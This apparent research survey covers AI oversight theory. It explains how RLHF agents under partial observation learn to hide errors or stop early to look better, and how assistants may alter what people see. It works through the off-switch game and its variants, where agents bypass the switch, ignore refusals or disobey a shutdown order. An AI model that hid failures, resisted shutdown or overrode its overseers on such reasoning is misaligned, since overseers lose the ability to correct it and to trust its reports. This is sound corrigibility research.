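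More suspicion does not always help. Suppose installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying to install CUDA returns an average of −2.5 with errors logged and −3.4 with errors hidden. But training never selects stopping, whatever h is, because an attempt with errors hidden produces the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better one if it succeeds.

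If h is below 83%, the agent learns to try the installation and hide its failures. Above 83%, it learns to try with errors logged, which loses 3.5 compared with stopping. The second case is overjustification. Stopping would look like a hidden failure, so the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail.

### Needless verbose logs

In the opposite case, the log leaves out successes. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy successfully has a reward of 5, and a failed attempt has a reward of −1. By default, the log includes a message about NumPy only if the installation fails. A verbose setting also logs success, but in a long message the person would rather not see, which lowers the reward for success by r.

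If the log mentions only Python, either NumPy installed silently or the agent never tried. Let d be the probability that the person gives to a silent success. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the options compare as follows, leaving out the reward for Python because every plan earns it:

| Plan | True average return | How it looks if d = 0.1 | How it looks if d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
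| Install NumPy, default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Stopping appears to be worth 5d, so the verbose log, which appears to be worth 1.5, looks better when d is below 0.3. For other chances of success p and penalties r, the threshold for d is [p(6 − r) − 1]/5. The agent learns to use the verbose log when d is below the threshold, which loses 0.5, and to stop after Python when d is above it, which lets the person assume that NumPy is there and loses 2.

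The agent never learns to use the default log, even though that is actually the best choice. This is because stopping produces the same log as a silent success, without risking a visible failure.

Stopping at d = 0.9 is deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the person no longer underrates the agent's work, even though the agent has explained nothing. That definition is therefore broader than the student example suggests.

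Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds by training agents on a simulated person's choices, with a 50% chance of success. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. The same was true in the NumPy example except in four settings, where the agent used the verbose log although the formula predicted it would stop.

### Further failures and evidence from language models

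The agent can also try to hide bad luck. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, some runs begin in a bad state that the agent didn't cause. The agent gives up a real reward on the way so that the person can't tell how the run began.

Changing how the person makes choices won't always help. Suppose an agent has three options, and the person can recognise the result of the first but can't tell the results of the second and third apart. The third is the best, but it occasionally ends in the first result. If the person's choices favour the appearance shared by the second and third, the agent learns to pick the second, because it always produces that appearance. If they favour the first result, the agent picks the first. However the person chooses, the third option is never the agent's unique best choice.

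These examples have only a handful of states, but there is also evidence from larger systems. Lang and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) as detailed evidence of deceptive behaviour in models whose evaluators had a partial view or limited time. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* also cites experiments by Williams and colleagues (2024), in which language models optimised for user feedback learned to manipulate and deceive. In an earlier example, from 2017, people evaluating a simulated robot hand misinterpreted its movements.

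### What a correct model of the person's view can recover

Even if the learner has the belief matrix and uses it to fit a reward function to the person's choices, it may be unable to tell some reward functions apart, however many comparisons it collects.

Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward function, with one number per state, into a return function, with one number per run. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some reward function can produce. The kernel of the belief matrix, ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that average to zero under the person's belief, whatever log the person sees. A change in both sets comes from a change to the rewards but would never affect the person's choices. Lang and colleagues call the intersection, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity, and prove that feedback determines the returns only up to a constant and a change in this set.

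The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages. Suppose the person considers both cases equally likely. If we add 100 to the reward for success with errors hidden and subtract 100 from the reward for success with errors logged, the average stays the same, and so do the person's choices. But an agent with the altered rewards would hide errors. This ambiguity can therefore change the best policy, unlike reward shaping with a potential.

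The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the person can't tell a silent success from stopping after Python. Three other runs have logs that identify them: doing nothing, failing to install NumPy after installing Python, and failing to install it without Python. The return for stopping after Python follows from these:

stopping after Python = failing with Python + doing nothing − failing without Python

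The person's value for the unclear log is a weighted average of this return and the return for a silent success. The learner has the average, the weights and one of the two returns, so it can calculate the other.

Lang and colleagues compared a learner that knew the belief matrix with one that assumed the person saw everything. With r = 1, the results were:

| Example | Chance of success | Person's belief | Learner assumes a full view | Learner knows the belief matrix | Truly best plan |
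|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | h = 0.5 | hide errors | hide errors | log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | h = 0.9 | try, log errors | stop | stop |
| NumPy | 50% | d = 0.9 | stop | default log | default log |
| NumPy | 50% | d = 0.1 | verbose log | default log | default log |

Knowing the belief matrix fixed three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the rewards remain ambiguous there. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. These were small synthetic tests with 28 pairs of runs, and the learner had the simulated person's exact choice probabilities and beliefs. Where ambiguity remains, even correct modelling can lead to worse behaviour than maximising J_obs. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which this happens with some of the reward functions that fit the feedback.

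Random errors in what the person sees can be easier to correct than systematic gaps. Suppose a sensor reports whether a room is clean or dirty and is right 90% of the time, and the person initially thinks both are equally likely. If a clean room is worth 10 more than a dirty one, the person values a "clean" reading 8 more than a "dirty" one, because each reading leaves a 10% chance of the other state. A learner that knows the sensor's accuracy can calculate the true difference of 10 from the 8. If both kinds of room always gave the same reading, the learner would have no difference in value between readings to use in this calculation.

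### When the model of the person's view is slightly wrong

In practice, a learner would know the belief matrix only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the matrix causes only a small error in the inferred returns. If the matrix is off by at most ρ, the error in the returns is at most

ρ · ‖G‖ · XY(12XY² + 1)

Here ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true returns and Y measures the size of the belief matrix. X is large when some change to the rewards would barely affect the person's choices. With Y = 1, X = 2 and ρ = 0.001, the error is at most 5% of ‖G‖. With X = 20, the bound rises to nearly five times ‖G‖, which is too large to be useful. A belief matrix can therefore leave no ambiguity in theory but still give results too imprecise to rely on. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the model, including the discount factor, is right.

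Writing down a belief matrix for a real log with thousands of lines would be impractical, and different people would need different matrices. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that affect the reward. They also suggest combining judgements that take little effort and use a partial view with more laborious ones that use a full view, or letting the person question the agent about what happened. Questioning the agent would require a reliable way to find out what it knows, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

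### When the learner can't see the state either

So far, the learner has seen every state and only the person's view has been limited. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) consider a learner that has only a record of actions and observations. It uses an estimated POMDP to form beliefs about the hidden states, then uses those beliefs to fit a reward function to the person's comparisons. They assume that the person chooses according to the exact beliefs that a correct POMDP would give, so all the errors come from the learner.

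Let ε be a limit on the average error in the learner's beliefs over a run, and N the number of comparisons. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the error in the estimated reward parameters is at most

C₁/√N + C₂ · ε/√ζ + C₃ · √ζ

The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the task. The number ζ is part of Zolnouri and Cayci's error measure, and makes it cover reward features that hardly vary between the recordings. Lowering ζ increases the second term but reduces the third. Setting ζ in proportion to ε balances the two terms, and both then shrink in proportion to √ε.

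More comparisons reduce only the first term. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and halving the other two terms takes beliefs that are four times as accurate. Once N is around 1/ε, times a constant that depends on the task, further comparisons do little to improve the guarantee. But the guarantee is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that an error of order √ε remains after unlimited comparisons.

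The bound is most useful for showing how the error changes with N and ε, because the constants C₁ and C₂ can be very large. Both are divided by a number that shrinks exponentially as the runs get longer. For runs of ten steps, with feature vectors and reward weights of length at most 1, that number is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The proof also needs errors in the learner's beliefs to fade instead of building up. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states under the same action. It is 1 if the current state makes no difference to the next one, and 0 if two states can never lead to the same place. Let κ_Φ be the corresponding overlap for observations. Zolnouri and Cayci require

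α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.5, and the expected belief error never exceeds twice the bound on the error added at each step. If κ_P is 0.5 instead, α is 1.25 and the theorem gives no guarantee. If part of the hidden state never changes, κ_P is 0 and there is again no guarantee. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an assistance POMDP, which treats a fixed reward parameter θ as part of the hidden state.

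### Assistants that interfere with what the person sees

An agent trained with RLHF hides errors because hiding them earns a higher rating. In an assistance game, the agent instead tries to maximise the person's true reward, which can give it a reason to reveal errors.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* gives an example in which logging is off by default and an installation succeeds half the time. The person then chooses whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation and averages 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on.

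An action counts as observation interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of the first. The paper proves that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the person also plays optimally. It then identifies three reasons why even an assistant with the right goals might interfere.

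The first reason for an assistant to hide something from a person is to pass on private information. Suppose a person sees a list of ten versions of a program, only one of which works on their computer. The assistant knows which one but can't tell them directly. If the person picks at random, they succeed one time in ten. If the assistant removes the other nine from the list, they always succeed. Private information also affects whether an agent should let a person switch it off.

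Removing entries makes the list less informative if we consider each action separately. But a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list, because they can infer that the remaining version works. The paper proves that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when we judge interference over the whole policy. The assistant also wouldn't need to remove anything if it could tell the person which version to choose, but messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

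The second reason for the assistant to alter what the person sees is to find out what the person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processing, and the assistant will later choose for them between an ordinary computer and one built for graphics processing. If the assistant makes one of the first two look like a graphics machine, it can learn from the person's choice which kind they prefer.

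The assistant wouldn't need this trick if it and the person could exchange messages freely, or if they had agreed that picking the first computer meant a preference for graphics machines. The paper avoids calling such behaviour "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Someone who trusts the display without knowing the policy would end up with a false belief.

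The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4, so a noisily rational person with β = 1 picks it 98% of the time, for an average value of 3.93. With the manual, they pick it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86.

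The summary does better by making small decisions look more important than they are. This advantage depends on the person being more careless when less is at stake, and the paper leaves tests with real people to future work.

A simulation shows how these reasons trade off. In it, a person chose one of five products, each with one quality that the person could see and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products before the person chose. When the assistant had no private information, every additional product it hid lowered the average reward. As it gained private information, hiding more products became worthwhile, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, it was best to hide all but one product, so that the assistant in effect made the choice.

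In all these cases the assistant shares the person's goals and has a correct model. An assistant with wrong information about which versions work could remove the only good one from the list, and the person couldn't tell from the list that it had been removed. The paper suggests that AI systems could disclose when they are withholding information and let users override the decision.

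## Why an uncertain agent accepts an off switch, and when it stops

A user can override an agent only if the agent leaves the override working. An agent that treats its reward function as settled can usually lose from having an off switch, because it can't finish its task once switched off. An agent that is unsure what the user wants can also gain from the switch, because a user who presses it probably has a reason. But the loss can outweigh the gain, even if the agent's reward model is correct.

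### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the question to a single decision. An agent is considering an action that is worth U to the human, while doing nothing is worth 0. The human knows U, and the agent has only a belief about it. The agent can act at once, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. Both receive the same payoff, as in any assistance game:

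| Agent's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

"Act" covers every way of bypassing the human, from disabling the switch to simply not asking.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is worth E[π(U) · U], where E is the average over the agent's belief. Acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the better of these two:

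Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action if U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting gives the larger of U and 0. Neither acting nor switching off ever gives more, so neither can have a higher average, and Δ is never negative.

If acting looks better than switching off, waiting improves on acting only when U is negative, so Δ is the probability of a negative U times the average loss in that case. If switching off looks better, Δ is the probability of a positive U times the average gain in that case. The robot that was 70% sure its owner wanted the mug cleared expected 1 from acting at once and 2.8 from waiting for an owner who never errs. The difference of 1.8 is the 30% chance of a mistake times the 6 points it would lose.

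An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, since a rational human would only confirm its choice. Δ is then 0, or negative if the human might answer wrongly. The incentive to wait also disappears if the human's choice doesn't depend on U. If someone pressed the switch at random with probability q, waiting would be worth (1 − q) · E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0.

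### What an answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the version that I. J. Good published in 1967. In it, an agent has a fixed set of options and can make a free observation before choosing. On average, observing first is at least as good as choosing at once, because the agent can always ignore the observation and choose as it would have anyway. In the off-switch game, a rational human's answer reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the agent needs to know.

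As the agent becomes more confident, the user's answer becomes less valuable to it. Neth illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The assistant believes that the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If it asks first, the user will agree with 60% probability, and the bookings the user agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

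Now suppose the range is −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant's incentive to ask has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, and a small problem with the user's answers would be enough to cancel it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of each move for any belief and any rate of human error. By their formula, waiting is better than acting if the harm the human would prevent is greater than the good the human would block:

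P(U < 0) · P(human stops a bad action) · average loss > P(U > 0) · P(human blocks a good action) · average gain

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human gives the wrong answer with probability e. The two moves are then worth

acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

waiting: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Waiting is better than acting only if 1 − p is greater than e, so the agent should let the human decide only if it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. If p is less than e, switching off is better than waiting. At p = 0.99 and e = 0.05, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so the agent acts. The human would catch 95% of bad actions, but bad actions are rare, and the human would also block 5% of the good ones. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses the same two probabilities to map when an agent should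 defer.

This rule assumes that a bad action loses as much as a good one gains. If a bad action lost L instead of 10, the agent at p = 0.99 would wait whenever 0.01 × 0.95 × L exceeded 0.99 × 0.05 × 10, or when L was above about 52. An agent that is 99% confident can therefore still have good reason to ask before an action that could go badly wrong.

People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a noisily rational human and an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They show that

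Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with U, and a correction is an answer that overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the value that the human's judgement adds, and the second is the value that corrections would lose if they came at random. For a noisily rational human, the two terms are equal when σ² = 2β|μ|, and the agent waits if its variance σ² is larger. With μ = 4 and β = 2, it waits if σ is above 4. If the human is much more careless, with β = 20, σ has to be above 12.6.

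An agent is sometimes right to act without giving a person the chance to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether something was wrong.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a person's mistakes as deliberate attempts to get the worst outcome. In their version, the human makes ordinary mistakes, and the agent learns what the human wants from a record of choices. They again find that the agent stays under supervision if the human is rational, but if the human sometimes errs, it does so only if it keeps track of its uncertainty.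 A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate of the human's preferences has no uncertainty to weigh against the human's mistakes, so it has no reason to defer.

Benavoli and colleagues also point out that a person can look unreliable without making any mistakes. Someone who must choose between two answers they cannot compare may pick differently each time, and the agent will treat this as error. This raises its estimate of e, which by the rule above makes it less willing to wait.

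### Confidence the agent has not earned

The agent chooses using its own probability estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 99% sure that each action of a certain kind is good, but only 70% of them are. It would average 4 if it acted every time and 6.5 if it waited every time. The agent expects 9.8 from acting, so it doesn't wait, and it never receives the refusals that might have corrected its estimate.

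Even a refusal might not stop the agent. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.99 that the action is good, learning that the human wants to stop it lowers that probability only to 0.84. Going ahead still has an expected value of 6.8, so the agent will do it if it can. An agent that started at 0.70 would drop to 0.11 and stop.

An agent that learns from a wrong model can quickly become this confident, like the robot whose owner wanted mugs left at weekends.

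A designer could make the agent less confident in every case, but if 0.99 is the right probability, an agent that always waits loses 0.4 per decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent that receives a noisy reading of what each customer wants. The agent earned the most when it was as uncertain as the reading justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but eventually lowered its average payoff, and the payoff fell more sharply when the agent had more actions to choose from.

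### Hearing a refusal and going ahead

Neth returns to the confident hotel assistant, which expects 40 from booking and 40.5 from asking. Suppose there is a small probability ε that the user's answer doesn't reflect what they want. They might misspeak, the assistant might mishear them, or they might be fooling themselves. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε is more than about 1.2%, and beyond that point the assistant books without asking.

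Good's theorem still holds here, so hearing the answer can't lower the assistant's expected payoff. But an assistant that defers must also do what the user says, so it gives up the option of booking after a refusal. At ε = 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening and then deciding freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever the user said. An agent with an incentive to learn from people may therefore still not obey them.

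One reply is that an agent should not always obey people who make mistakes, as Milli and colleagues also argue. Neth accepts that ignoring a refusal can be reasonable when the agent has a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to help designers who can't write down the right reward function. If the agent's deference depends on its prior over reward functions, those designers have to choose the right prior instead, which may be just as hard.

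Neth worries most about irreversible actions, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A large possible loss makes an agent much more willing to defer. If the hotel assistant gave 1% probability to a loss of 1,000 and kept its old belief for the other 99%, it would defer unless the user's answers were wrong more than about 21% of the time, up from 1.2%. An agent that takes disaster seriously will therefore defer even to quite unreliable supervisors. The dangerous agent is one whose prior gives the disaster almost no weight, which supports Neth's point about priors.

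Neth's other objection is that an agent may not want to learn. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so real agents would have to approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of a faulty update creates some situation in which the agent should turn down free information. This shows that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it would fail in decisions about an off switch.

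Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as a further limit that the agent in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are informative. For an agent with p = 0.7 and a human who errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 6.5. If the agent could disable the switch, read the human's old messages and work out the right answer with a 1% error rate, it would expect 6.9. The agent would still be trying to do what the human wants, but it would no longer need the human's decision to learn what that is.

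### More than one round

The basic game ends after one decision, so an agent that switches off gives up no later opportunities. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that Freedman and Gleave (2022) relaxed this assumption and the assumption that asking carries no penalty.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and there are two actions, one worth −1 per round and the other worth 1. The agent doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to switch off. If the game had only one round, the agent should comply, because it couldn't get more than 0. But with 99 rounds left, it can get more by staying on, doing nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposing the other action. The human agrees, and they earn 99 over the remaining rounds.

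The agent ignores the command because the human has only two replies. The agent can infer from "switch off" that the proposed action is bad, but not that every other action is bad too. Its refusal to shut down is fairly mild, since it doesn't carry out the action the human rejected.

Adding a third reply, "wait", which means that the agent should stay on but not take the proposed action, fixes the problem. A rational human who knows that a better action exists will now say "wait". If the human says "switch off" instead, the agent can conclude that it has nothing worthwhile left to propose, so it has no reason to stay on.

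Human error can undo the repair. Suppose the agent initially considers the other action equally likely to be good or bad, and the human mixes up "wait" and "switch off" 5% of the time. After hearing "switch off", the agent still assigns a 5% probability to the other action being good. Proposing that action could gain 99 and loses nothing if the human refuses again. The proposal's expected value is about 5, so the agent stays on to ask again.

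People are more likely to misjudge longer proposals. A person can judge a proposal to wash one plate more easily than a schedule for a month of housework. The agent could get more reliable answers by asking about one small step at a time, but it would have to ask far more often.

Every question takes some of the human's time. If this reduces the value of asking by c, the incentive to wait falls by c. Suppose a household robot takes 200 small actions a day, each worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −10 otherwise, and its owner never makes mistakes. Asking before each action raises its expected value from 9.8 to 9.9. If each interruption subtracts 0.2, the expected daily total is 1,940 if the robot always asks and 1,960 if it never asks. The robot therefore never asks, and makes about two mistakes a day.

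In the off-switch game, this counts as bypassing the human, even though the robot has only skipped a question and might still stop at once if the owner told it to. An agent that sabotages its switch makes the same move in the game but is far more dangerous in practice.

### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the agent knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that is either legacy, which works on version 1.0, or modern, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

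| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 simply fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits, the user has to answer without knowing which kind of code it has. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the user agrees. Over the four combinations, this policy averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

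Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. An assistant that never consulted the user would average 1/2.

If the code is legacy, waiting would not help because the user's answers suit modern code. On version 1.0, the user would refuse and miss out on the 3 the code would have earned. On version 2.0, the user would agree and lose 1 anyway.

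The assistant in this example has the right reward function, correct beliefs and a perfectly rational user. It still bypasses the off switch half the time, and the user is better off by 3/4 on average. Bypassing the switch therefore doesn't prove that the reward function is wrong, or even that the agent and the human are in conflict.

### Who can have the whole decision

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always waiting if its observations are redundant, meaning that they add no information about the state once the human's observations are known. The original off-switch game is an example. If the human's observations are redundant instead, the assistant never needs to wait. Neither result requires either side to see the whole state.

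Communication can create this condition. If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, it can wait every time, and the average rises to 2, the most anyone could get with full information. But if the user can tell the assistant which version the computer runs, the assistant can also get 2 without ever waiting. Designers who want the human to keep the final say should therefore make sure the assistant can report what it knows.

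A partial report may not be enough to make the assistant defer. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it can send one more message. The pair's payoff can't fall when they can communicate more, but the best way to use the new message may involve less deference.

Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a second version of the file game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

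| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first, the user can see only the first digit of the version number. The assistant does best by always waiting. The user agrees when the version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 1.

When the user can see the full version number, the assistant does best by running type A without asking and waiting with type B. The user then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two, for an average payoff of 4/3. Seeing the extra digit lets the user approve type B on version 1.1, where it earns 3. But if the assistant also waited with type A and the user gave the same answers, the user would accept a loss of 2 on version 1.1 and refuse a gain of 1 on version 1.0. If the assistant still waited every time, the average payoff with the better-informed user would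 be only 7/6.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant may wait less when it has less information. A variation on the first file game shows how this can happen. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant has one of three equally likely kinds of code:

| | Modern | Patched | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | −5 | −1 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If the assistant can tell all three types of code apart, it should run universal code at once and ask the user about the other two, which the user will approve only on version 2.0. The average payoff is then 2. If it can't tell patched code from universal code, it does best to run both without asking, because asking would too often lead the user to refuse universal code. It now asks only about modern code, and the average payoff falls to 11/6 because it no longer gets the user's useful answer about patched code.

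These examples prove that such reversals are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they occur in practice. The reversals also occur when the user ignores what the assistant reveals by asking. Giving such a user more information can even lower the payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to keep the user less informed.

### When a request is not taken as a warning

Bypassing the user helps the user in the file game, but the same gap in knowledge can also do harm. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot can detect whether the shelf's bracket is failing, but its supervisor can't. The action is worth 430 to the supervisor if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. Each request for approval carries a penalty of 100. The robot can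 only go ahead or ask, and unlike the agent in the off-switch game, it can't cancel the action on its own.

The supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that the bracket is failing, so the action's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve it. The robot expects her approval, so a request would only reduce the reward. It therefore acts without asking, even when it knows that the bracket will give way.

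If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, the request would be a warning and the supervisor would stop the robot. Even though the robot is only 50% sure that it has this kind of supervisor, the understanding would be worth an average of 96 per proposal after the cost of asking. Tong shows that repeated rounds can also resolve the problem, as the supervisor learns from results or learns what a request means.

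### Whether the best joint policy is good enough

Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff in their game may not capture everything a person wants. Someone might value having the final say for its own sake, or want a margin of safety in case the model is wrong, and could then reasonably prefer the assistant that always waits, with an average payoff of 1, to the one that averages 7/4. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design for the same game that adds separate safety goals instead of relying on the agent's uncertainty.

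The user also has to work out which kind of assistant they have. If an assistant runs legacy code on version 2.0 without asking and the code fails, the user loses 1 and has had no chance to object. An overconfident assistant could have done the same, so to tell the two apart, the user would have to know what the assistant had seen and how it behaves in the other three cases.

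## A sign error that makes the agent ignore shutdown

In the off-switch game, an agent waits for the human because the human's answer might show that its plan is bad. If the agent's reward formula is mistyped, there may be no answer that can show it the plan is bad. Carey demonstrates this with a few small games. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, presents the games as a response to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in its announcement, *New paper*. For each game, Carey asks whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected reward.

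### The supervision POMDP with imperfection

Carey starts from the supervision POMDP, in which the human orders an action at each step and the agent decides whether to take it. The new version, the supervision POMDP with imperfection, makes two changes.

The agent's reward formula, R_R(s, a, θ), may differ from the human's, R_H(s, a, θ). Both θ and R_R are drawn from P₀ at the start. The agent has the correct prior over θ and updates it after each order, but it always treats R_R as correct.

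Second, some states are button states, the only states where the human can order a shutdown and the agent can carry it out. Shutting down takes the agent to an off state and ends the game.

The agent assumes that the human orders the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random, where ε is below 0.01. Unlike the noisily rational human, this human errs as often when the stakes are large as when they are small. The calculations below use ε = 0.01, the top of Carey's range.

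### A game without a shutdown option

The agent begins in a state with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The risky action gives no reward and leads to a middle state, where every action gives a reward of 2 − 52θ and ends the game. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent has the right formula for this reward with probability 0.9, and has 2 + 52θ instead with probability 0.1.

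| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 1 | 1 |
| Risky path, right formula | 2 | −50 |
| Risky path, faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

Let p be the agent's probability that θ = 1. With the right formula, the risky path is worth 2 − 52p, which is more than 1 only if p is below 1/52, or 1.9%. An agent with the right formula therefore follows every order, because an order to take the risky path lowers p from 50% to 0.5%, and an order to take the safe path raises it to 99.5%.

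With the faulty formula, the risky path is worth 2 + 52p. This is at least 2 for every p, so the agent chooses the risky path over the safe one at every belief. An order can affect this choice only by changing p, so it has no effect.

In this case the order doesn't change p. Under the faulty formula, the risky path is best for both values of θ, so the agent treats an order to take the safe path as a slip, and it assumes slips are equally likely for either value. A noisily rational model of the human would make matters worse. With β = 2, the model predicts that a human with θ = 0, who has only 1 at stake, would wrongly order the safe path 38% of the time, while a human with θ = 1, who has 53 at stake, would almost never do so. The agent would therefore take the order as near-proof that θ = 0, when the human gave it because θ = 1. If someone convinced the agent that θ = 1, it would expect 54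 from the risky path and prefer that path more strongly than before.

Nothing the agent could learn about θ would change what it does. The robot whose owner wanted mugs left at weekends drew a false conclusion from its owner's orders, but this agent would act wrongly even if it drew the correct one.

### How much damage the error does

Even with perfect orders, the human can do no better than this:

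| Agent's formula | θ | Probability | Highest reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0 | 45% | 2 | 0.90 |
| right | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |
| faulty | 0 | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| faulty | 1 | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05, so the human would be better off not playing. Carey reaches the same conclusion with a rougher calculation. The last case contributes −2.5, and the other 95% of cases cannot make up for it because no outcome is worth more than 2. Carey's 2018 conference version lists these joint probabilities, but its games, results and argument are the same.

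If the formula is faulty with probability q instead of 0.1, the highest achievable value is

(1 − q) × (2 + 1)/2 + q × (2 − 50)/2 = 1.5 − 25.5q

An agent that always obeyed a human who never slips would earn the 1.5. The 25.5 is the average loss from disobedience when the formula is faulty. The agent loses nothing if θ = 0 and 51 points, the difference between the two paths, if θ = 1. The value reaches zero when q is about 5.9%. If q is above 2%, the human would do better with a machine that always took the safe path for a reward of 1.

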